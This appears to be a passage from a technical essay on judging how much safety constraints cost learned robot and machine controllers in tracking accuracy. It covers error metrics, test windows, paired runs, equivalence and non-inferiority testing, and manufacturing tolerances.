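A comparison of controllers should list simulator training in its own column, as *Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) does for learned excavator controllers. One earlier controller needed only 10 minutes on the machine, but it had already trained in simulation. The paper's own controller learned from scratch on an 11.5-ton excavator, with no training in simulation.

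Computing time can also increase tracking error. Morales-Cuadrado, Baird and colleagues, in *Lightweight Tracking Control for Computationally Constrained Aerial Systems with the Newton-Raphson Method*, flew a small blimp with several controllers that did not learn. The control loop allowed 25 milliseconds per step, but a predictive controller, which solves a planning problem at every step, needed 51 to 73 milliseconds on average. On all eight flight paths, its root-mean-square error was higher than that of a simple controller that needed less than 1 millisecond. In simulation without the time limit, the predictive controller was the most accurate. Predictive safety filters also solve planning problems, so a safe learner that uses one may track poorly on hardware because its computer is too slow. The log should include the longest computing time per step as well as the average.

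### Measuring the final error

Final error requires a measure and a window. Over N samples with errors e₁ to e_N, the usual measures are

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |e_k|

root-mean-square error = √[(1/N) Σ e_k²]

maximum error = the largest |e_k|

Mean absolute error, root-mean-square error and maximum error can rank two controllers differently. Suppose one controller is always 1 millimetre off, while the other is 0.5 millimetres off for 90% of the time and 4 millimetres off for the rest. The second has a lower mean absolute error, 0.85 millimetres compared with 1, but a higher root-mean-square error, 1.35, and a higher maximum, 4. A safe learner may well resemble the second controller, because a position limit causes errors only where the reference goes near or beyond it. Safety would then appear to worsen tracking much more when judged by the maximum error than by the mean.

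The maximum also grows with the length of the window. For independent Gaussian noise, the largest of 100 samples averages about 2.5 standard deviations and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9. Maxima can be compared only between windows of equal length. The 95th percentile, the level that 95% of the errors stay below, depends much less on window length.

Starting the window too early can change the result completely. Morales-Cuadrado and colleagues also flew a physical quadrotor on ten flight paths, each of which began and ended with a hover. Going from the hover to the path and back made the reference jump. Without these transitions, the predictive controller had the lower root-mean-square error on all ten paths. With them, the simpler controller was better on six. On a vertical circle, the simpler controller's error was about 12 centimetres either way, while the predictive controller's rose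 from 3 to 15. (The team used the best run of each controller on each path, which hides how much the runs varied. A test of learners should include every run.)

Kunapuli and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. Their learned drone controller had a root-mean-square position error of 12 centimetres, compared with 16 for the classical one, because it recovered faster from the initial displacement. However, the classical controller's error eventually fell to zero and the learned one's did not. A short test therefore favours the controller that recovers faster, while a longer test gives more weight to final error.

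If a test stops too early, a slow learner can look inaccurate. In the two-curve example, averaging the last ten of 50 cycles gives an error of about 1.10 millimetres for the unconstrained learner and 2.05 for the safe one. The apparent gap of 0.94 millimetres is more than nine times the true gap. Comparing the last ten cycles with the ten before would reveal the mistake, because the safe learner's average error is still falling by 0.61 millimetres between them. Both learners should run until this fall is well below the smallest difference of interest, which takes the safe learner more than 100 cycles in this example.

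Exploration adds error, so it helps to evaluate the controller with learning switched off. Canales and colleagues froze their controllers after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training and tested each on the same sequences of targets. Such a test measures what the controller has learned, but leaves out the error the user experiences during learning. A controller that never stops adapting also needs a test with learning on, because freezing it removes the ability being tested.

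### On the path but late

The tracking error used so far depends on timing, and Canales and colleagues call it time-indexed error. They also measure contour error, the distance to the nearest point on the path, which ignores timing. An excavator shovel moving at 27 centimetres per second that is on its path but 0.07 seconds late has a time-indexed error of 1.9 centimetres and a contour error of zero.

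The table gives both errors, in centimetres, for the controller that they trained on the excavator to keep to a schedule.

| Training time | Mean, time-indexed | Mean, contour | Maximum, time-indexed | Maximum, contour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2.7 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 7.5 |
| 40 minutes | 2.2 | 0.98 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| 60 minutes | 2.0 | 0.72 | 9.9 | 5.3 |

The contour error was roughly half the time-indexed error or less for the same controller on the same movements. A study that reports contour error for a safe learner and time-indexed error for an unconstrained one could therefore hide a twofold loss of accuracy. Even if a study uses contour error for both learners, it can miss the delay when a safety filter slows a machine near a limit without moving it off its path. That delay may not matter when a shovel follows a slope, but it does when a drone has to meet a moving target.

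Contour error is hard to interpret without the speed. After an hour, a second controller, rewarded for both speed and accuracy along the path, had a mean contour error of 0.82 centimetres, slightly worse than the scheduled controller's 0.72. But it averaged 44 centimetres per second, compared with the scheduled controller's 27.

To compare machines that move at different speeds, Canales and colleagues divide the largest error by the highest speed:

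ρ_M = |e|_max / v_max

The result is a time, and lower is better. For the faster controller it is 5.0/139, or about 0.04 seconds. This is one step of the excavator's control loop, so the largest error equals the distance the shovel travels in one step at top speed. That figure uses contour error, but earlier studies of learned excavator controllers report time-indexed error, with values between 0.10 and 0.27 seconds. The fair comparison is therefore with the scheduled controller's time-indexed value of 0.12 seconds. The scheduled controller reached this value after 20 minutes on the machine, whereas two of the three earlier controllers needed 100 and 150 minutes. The shorter training time is promising but uncertain, because the earlier controllers ran on a slightly larger excavator and Canales and colleagues trained only once for each objective.

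ρ_M can hide an improvement. Between 20 and 60 minutes of training, the scheduled controller's largest time-indexed error fell from 16.3 to 9.9 centimetres, but ρ_M stayed at 0.12 because the top speed also fell, from 137 to 82 centimetres per second. The largest error and the highest speed may also occur at different moments, so a brief burst of speed can halve ρ_M without improving accuracy. ρ_M can also penalise a safe learner for its speed limit. If the learner is limited to 50 centimetres per second and has a largest error of 4 centimetres, its ρ_M is 0.08. An unconstrained learner with a top speed of 100 centimetres per second and a largest error of 7 centimetres gets a better score, 0.07, despite straying further from its path. ρ_M should therefore be reported alongside the error and the speed.

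The team limited the excavator's valve commands to half of their range in the first episode and widened the limit by a tenth of the range per episode. A separate rule suppressed commands that would push a joint out of its range. The team did not train the controller without these restrictions, so their effect is unknown, but it was probably small. Each episode consisted of ten movements of about six seconds, so the full command range was available after roughly five minutes of movement. Even if the controller had learned nothing in that time, the delay would have been about five minutes in an hour.

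### What a report must contain

A reader can check a claimed cost of safety only if the report contains:

- the task, the starting states and the limits, including how strictly each limit applies
- the substitute for the unconstrained run, if there was one, and which parts of training and testing took place in simulation
- the starting controller, the earlier data and the number of tuning attempts for each learner
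- the change in conditions, its measured effect on a fixed controller and whether the learners received information about it
- the number and order of runs, including failed ones
- full learning curves, with trials, machine time, computing time and resets listed separately
- the final error, with its definition, its window and the machine's speed
- the frequency and size of violations, and every intervention by a filter or a person

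## Judging whether a small difference in final error matters

Suppose that, in a careful comparison, the safe learner is 0.1 millimetres less accurate than the unconstrained one. The engineer has to decide whether the difference would appear again if someone repeated the whole comparison, and whether it affects the machine's work. Even a repeatable difference may be harmless, and the test may be unable to detect a small difference that does affect the work.

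### What the machine and its sensor can resolve

A machine sent to the same position twice stops in two slightly different places, and two international standards define how to measure this scatter. ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2011), the draft of what is now ISO 230-2, covers single machine axes. The machine approaches each of several targets repeatedly, and the tester calculates the mean deviation and standard deviation s at each. For approaches from one direction, repeatability is the largest value of 4s at any target. Accuracy is the distance from the lowest value of the mean minus 2s to the highest value of the mean plus 2s, so smaller is better. If the mean deviations range from −1 to +3 micrometres and s is 0.5 everywhere, the repeatability is 2 micrometres and the accuracy is 6.

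ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), known as ISO 9283, covers robot arms and has separate measures for accuracy along a path and for drift. It allows a comparison between robots only if the test region, loads, speeds, paths, cycles and environment are the same. According to Hexagon's *ISO9283 Basics*, a vendor's summary, the standard calls for 30 cycles to measure accuracy at a position, 10 for accuracy along a path and eight hours for drift. The experimenter should switch learning off before these tests, as in other tests of final error.

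The sensor also adds scatter. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (2025) reports optical measurements of a positioning stage, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 micrometres for repeated short moves and 0.4 micrometres for moves of 250 micrometres. The stage may be more repeatable than that, but the measurement is too noisy to show it.

Sensor noise can also make two learners look more alike than they are. Independent noise adds to the squared error, so with noise of 0.4 micrometres, true root-mean-square errors of 0.2 and 0.3 appear as 0.45 and 0.50, which roughly halves the difference between them.

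To measure how much the machine and sensor together make the final error vary, the experimenter can run one fixed controller in pairs and compare the two runs in each pair. If they often differ by 0.1 millimetres, a difference of 0.1 millimetres between one safe run and one unconstrained run does not show that the two learners differ. More runs of each learner can still reveal a real difference of that size, because random scatter averages out.

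### One learning run is one data point

A 2.4-second trial on the linear motor axis described earlier contains about 48,000 control steps, but these are not independent measurements because they share the same gains, oil temperature and learning history. Krishnamachari (2026) warns in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that counting such samples as independent can make a confidence interval more than ten times too narrow. He recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its final error, and calculating statistics from those numbers.

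Each run of a learning method should start training from scratch. The 1.2-centimetre difference between the real drones came from five flights of each policy, which show how consistently a policy flies but not how much it would change if it were trained again. Training runs can vary widely. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) ran 30 learners with the same algorithm in the same simulated maze and found a wide gap between the best and the worst.

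Pairing the runs removes the variation that both learners share. If their final errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r, the difference within a pair has the variance

s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

Suppose each learner's final error has a standard deviation of 0.3 millimetres across runs, mostly because of temperature, and the correlation r between the two learners' errors in paired runs is 0.875. Then s_d, the standard deviation of the paired differences, is 0.15 millimetres. Without pairing, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.42 millimetres, and the experimenter would need eight times as many runs for the same precision.

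With n pairs and a mean difference d, the confidence interval for the true difference is

d ± t × s_d/√n

where t depends on n and on the confidence level. For a 95% interval, t is 2.57 with 6 pairs and 2.09 with 20. The formula assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which is hard to check with 6 pairs.

Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs and measures how much the result varies. Krishnamachari cautions that its intervals are too narrow with fewer than about 8 runs. *Position* (2024) recommends at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment, because in computer experiments bootstrap intervals from fewer runs often missed the true value. That recommendation is for comparing algorithms across a set of environments, so it may not apply to one paired difference on one machine, but it is a reason to distrust a bootstrap interval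 from five runs.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal accuracy

Suppose the safe learner's final error is 0.1 millimetres higher on average, with s_d = 0.15, and the engineer could accept a difference of up to 0.2. The table shows what the engineer could conclude from 6 pairs and from 20.

| Pairs | 95% interval (mm) | 90% interval (mm) | Difference from zero shown? | Difference below 0.2 mm shown? |
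|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.06 to 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.22 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Yes | Yes |

With 6 pairs, the 95% interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The interval also includes 0.26, which would be an unacceptable difference, so we can't conclude either that the learners differ or that they are equally accurate. With 20 pairs, the difference is statistically significant but small enough to accept.

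An experiment with few runs is likely to miss a real difference in final error. If the true difference is 0.1, an experiment with 6 pairs of runs will miss it about three times in four, which can wrongly suggest that safety has no effect on final error. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs to control this risk.

In equivalence testing, the experimenter chooses an acceptable difference Δ and starts from the assumption that the learners differ by at least that much. The experimenter then tries to reject both the claim that the true difference is Δ or more and the claim that it is −Δ or less. If a one-sided test rejects each claim at the 5% level, the learners count as equivalent to within Δ. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence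 interval for the difference to lie between −Δ and Δ. Krishnamachari uses the 95% interval, which is stricter.

According to *Replication of null results*, equivalence testing began in clinical trials, typically of treatments that were cheaper or had fewer side effects than the established one. A safe learner has a similar advantage because it causes fewer crashes. Higher accuracy would not be a drawback, so an engineer usually needs only the test against Δ, called a non-inferiority test.

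Equivalence can take many trials to establish. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of computing actions from the same trained robot policy. They set an acceptable difference of 3 percentage points in success rate, ran the trials in pairs and kept the experimenter from knowing which version was running. In simulation, 23 of 36 comparisons showed equivalence. On a physical arm, they ran 400 trials per version for each of six models, and none of the intervals for the difference fell within 3 points, so they did not claim equivalence there. One model succeeded in 79.0% of trials with the slow version and 78.5% with the fast one, but its interval ran from −3 to +4 points.

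A trial scored only as success or failure gives little information. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Tracking error is continuous, so comparing it usually takes fewer trials. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives sample sizes for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. If the equivalence margin Δ is half of s_d, the standard deviation of the paired differences, the experimenter needs about 35 pairs, and halving Δ quadruples that number. With the original Δ, a true difference of Δ/2 raises the number from 35 pairs to about 100.

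### A permanent gap adds up

Once a difference is known to be real, how much it matters depends on how long it lasts. In the earlier example of two learning curves, the slower start added 88 millimetre-cycles of error. The steady gap of 0.1 millimetres adds the same amount after 88/0.1 = 880 cycles, or 73 minutes at 5 seconds per cycle.

The break-even point is only as certain as the gap used to calculate it. The interval from 20 pairs, 0.03 to 0.17 millimetres, puts the break-even point between about 520 and 2,900 cycles. The interval from 6 pairs includes zero, so there may be no break-even point.

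The calculation also assumes that every error, however small, does some harm, as when a cutting tool leaves extra material that someone has to remove. If the user doesn't notice errors below a certain size, adding them up is meaningless.

### Tolerances magnify small changes

Many products are acceptable up to a limit of error and worthless beyond it. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and the limit is three standard deviations away in either direction. About 0.27% of parts then fail. If the spread grows by 10%, the limit is only 2.73 standard deviations away, and the failure rate more than doubles to 0.64%.

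Adding a constant offset of half a standard deviation to every error also raises rejects to about 0.64%, while the root-mean-square error rises by 12%. However, an offset is easier to remove, because an engineer can measure it and correct the reference. A safety margin that always stops the machine slightly short may produce such an offset, but correcting the reference will not help if the safety filter still blocks the motion.

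The effect depends on where the tolerance limit is. At two standard deviations, the same 10% increase in spread raises rejects from 4.6% to 6.9%. At six, it multiplies them by about 25, but only from 2 to 50 parts per billion, which hardly any user would notice. The normal distribution predicts such rare errors poorly, particularly for a safe learner whose errors cluster near a position limit. Counting the errors that exceed the tolerance is better when there are enough of them.

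A difference in final error far too small to matter for a robot arm could ruin the product in chip production. *Sparse Iterative Learning Control with Application to a Wafer Stage* (2017) describes a stage that moves a silicon wafer up to a metre and can position it to within a nanometre. *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021) reports that advanced chips tolerate a few nanometres of misalignment between layers, and links this misalignment to the share of usable chips.

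### Equal averages with different worst cases

Two learners can have the same average final error and still differ in ways that matter. Suppose one ends every run with an error of 1.0 millimetre, while the other ends nine runs in ten at 0.8 and the tenth at 2.8, which also averages 1.0. If the tolerance is 1.5, the first learner always passes and the second fails one run in ten. An equivalence test on the average would not detect this difference, so the experimenter should also report the worst run and the share of runs within tolerance.

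Averages over tasks can also hide differences. In the physical experiments by Sujit and colleagues, the two versions of one model had overall success rates of 79.0% and 78.5%, but the slow version closed an oven door in 87% of trials and the fast version in 74%. The versions are therefore not interchangeable for a user who only needs the door closed. The fast version opened the door more often, 73% to 63%, though that difference was not statistically significant. A safe learner is likely to show a similar split between movements near a limit and movements far from it, so the two need separate results.

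### Clearances and chains of errors

A small increase in error can also use up the remaining clearance to a limit. If a carriage must pass a fixed part at a distance of 0.5 millimetres and its largest error is 0.4 millimetres, an extra 0.1 millimetres of error would leave no clearance.

Chip designers allow for alignment error by making layers overlap more than the connection needs. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) subtracts the alignment error, taken at three standard deviations, from the designed overlap to find how much overlap remains in a bad case. Optical lithography aligns layers to within about 0.5 micrometres, so a designed overlap of 0.8 micrometres leaves 0.3 micrometres. An extra 0.1 micrometres of error would remove a third of that remaining overlap. Electron beams align layers to within about 0.05 micrometres, so an extra 0.1 micrometres would be twice the normal error.

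Errors can also grow as they pass through a chain, so a test of one joint in a robot arm does not show the total error at the tip. In a stretched arm with joints 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 metres from the tip, an error of 0.01 degrees at each joint moves the tip by 0.17, 0.10 and 0.05 millimetres respectively. The tip is off by 0.33 millimetres if the errors all point the same way, and typically by about 0.21 millimetres if they are independent.

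A small error can also matter when it repeats over many steps. *POKEMON* (2025) describes a printer that marked a column of ten crosshairs, programmed to be 20 micrometres apart. The first and last were on average 179.7 micrometres apart instead of 180, a shortfall of about 0.03 micrometres per step. The printer's stage has a stated error of about 1 micrometre per step, so this shortfall would be unnoticeable in a single step. If it stayed the same, it would add up to 3.3 micrometres over 100 steps. Independent errors of that size would add up to only about 0.3 micrometres, because many would cancel. A safe learner that always falls slightly short is therefore worse in a long chain than one that misses by the same amount equally often on both sides.

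### When a small loss is a fair price

A small loss of accuracy often does not matter. If a gripper can pick up a part anywhere within 2 mm of its centre and the arm's largest error is 0.5 mm, it can still pick up the part with another 0.1 mm of error. An error can also be harmless because of when it occurs. *Practical Fractional-Order Variable-Gain Super-Twisting Control* (2021) separates a wafer stage's error during acceleration from its error during scanning, when accuracy matters most. It suggests starting the scan only after the error has fallen far enough. If a safe learner is less accurate only during acceleration, the only effect may be a slightly longer wait before scanning.

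Larger errors from other sources can also make the difference unimportant. According to the ISO draft, correcting measurements for temperature typically leaves an uncertainty of at least 2 micrometres per metre for each degree away from 20 °C. For a half-metre axis at 30 °C, that is at least 10 micrometres, so a difference of 1 micrometre between two controllers would rarely decide whether a part fits.

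A small difference in final error can matter even when day-to-day drift is larger. If drift has a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres and the safe learner adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total rises to 0.51. With a rejection limit of ±1.5 millimetres, the reject rate rises from 0.27% to about 0.33%. The engineer has to weigh that increase against the harm the safe learner prevents.

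At the earlier reject rates, a machine that makes 1,000 parts a day would have 2.7 rejects a day with the unconstrained learner and 6.4 with a safe learner whose spread is 10% larger. If a crash costs as much as 200 rejected parts, avoiding one crash offsets 54 days of extra rejects. The safe learner therefore costs less on a machine that has to learn again every month and would crash once each time with the unconstrained learner. On a machine that learns once and then runs for a year, the safe learner costs more, unless the crash could injure someone or destroy the machine.

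### Setting the acceptable difference before the test

The acceptable difference in final error should depend on what the machine is used for. Suppose the user can tolerate 0.5% rejects, the error limit is 3 millimetres in either direction, and the unconstrained learner's errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. A reject rate of 0.5% corresponds to a limit at 2.81 standard deviations, so the standard deviation may grow to 3/2.81, or about 1.07 millimetres, an acceptable difference of 0.07 millimetres. If a clearance or a chain of steps allows only 0.05 millimetres, that becomes the acceptable difference.

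The test must then measure the same quantity, which here is the spread of the errors, not the average error or the time to finish. If the paired differences in spread have a standard deviation of 0.15 millimetres, showing equivalence to within 0.07 millimetres takes about 40 pairs when the true difference is zero. Those 40 pairs require 80 runs, or about 22 hours of machine time if each run has 200 cycles of 5 seconds. A user who cannot spare 22 hours can either find a less noisy measurement or report the result as inconclusive.

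When a machine has a known tolerance, that tolerance is a better basis for judging a difference in error than the experiment's sensitivity or a convention from another field. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a practical criterion should use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect, but here that would give a less precise experiment a looser threshold. Tomek and colleagues note that drug regulators accept a generic drug if the 90% interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A 25% larger spread in error, matching the upper limit of that range, would raise rejects at a three-standard-deviation limit from 0.27% to 1.6%.

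Krishnamachari recommends basing the acceptable difference on a specification or a known noise floor and fixing it before seeing any data. A specification is the safer choice, because a sensor's noise can hide errors that matter to the user. The plan should also fix the number of pairs in advance. An experimenter who checks after every pair and stops as soon as the interval falls within the acceptable difference will declare equivalence too often.

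Some tests do allow checking after every pair. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for robot policies, partly because hardware comparisons often have only 10 to 60 trials. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1. The test starts with the number 1 and, after each pair, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier pairs. If the new policy is no better on average, the product has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence of improvement, whenever it happens. On data from real and simulated robots, the test needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods.

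An experimenter could adapt the method to test non-inferiority by adding the acceptable difference to the safe learner's score, but the saving may disappear. If a score of 0 means a spread of 2 millimetres and a score of 1 means no spread, an acceptable difference of 0.07 millimetres adds only 0.035 to the score, so the product grows slowly. By a rough calculation, when the learners are equally accurate, the product would take about 95 pairs to reach 20, more than twice the 40 pairs in the fixed plan.
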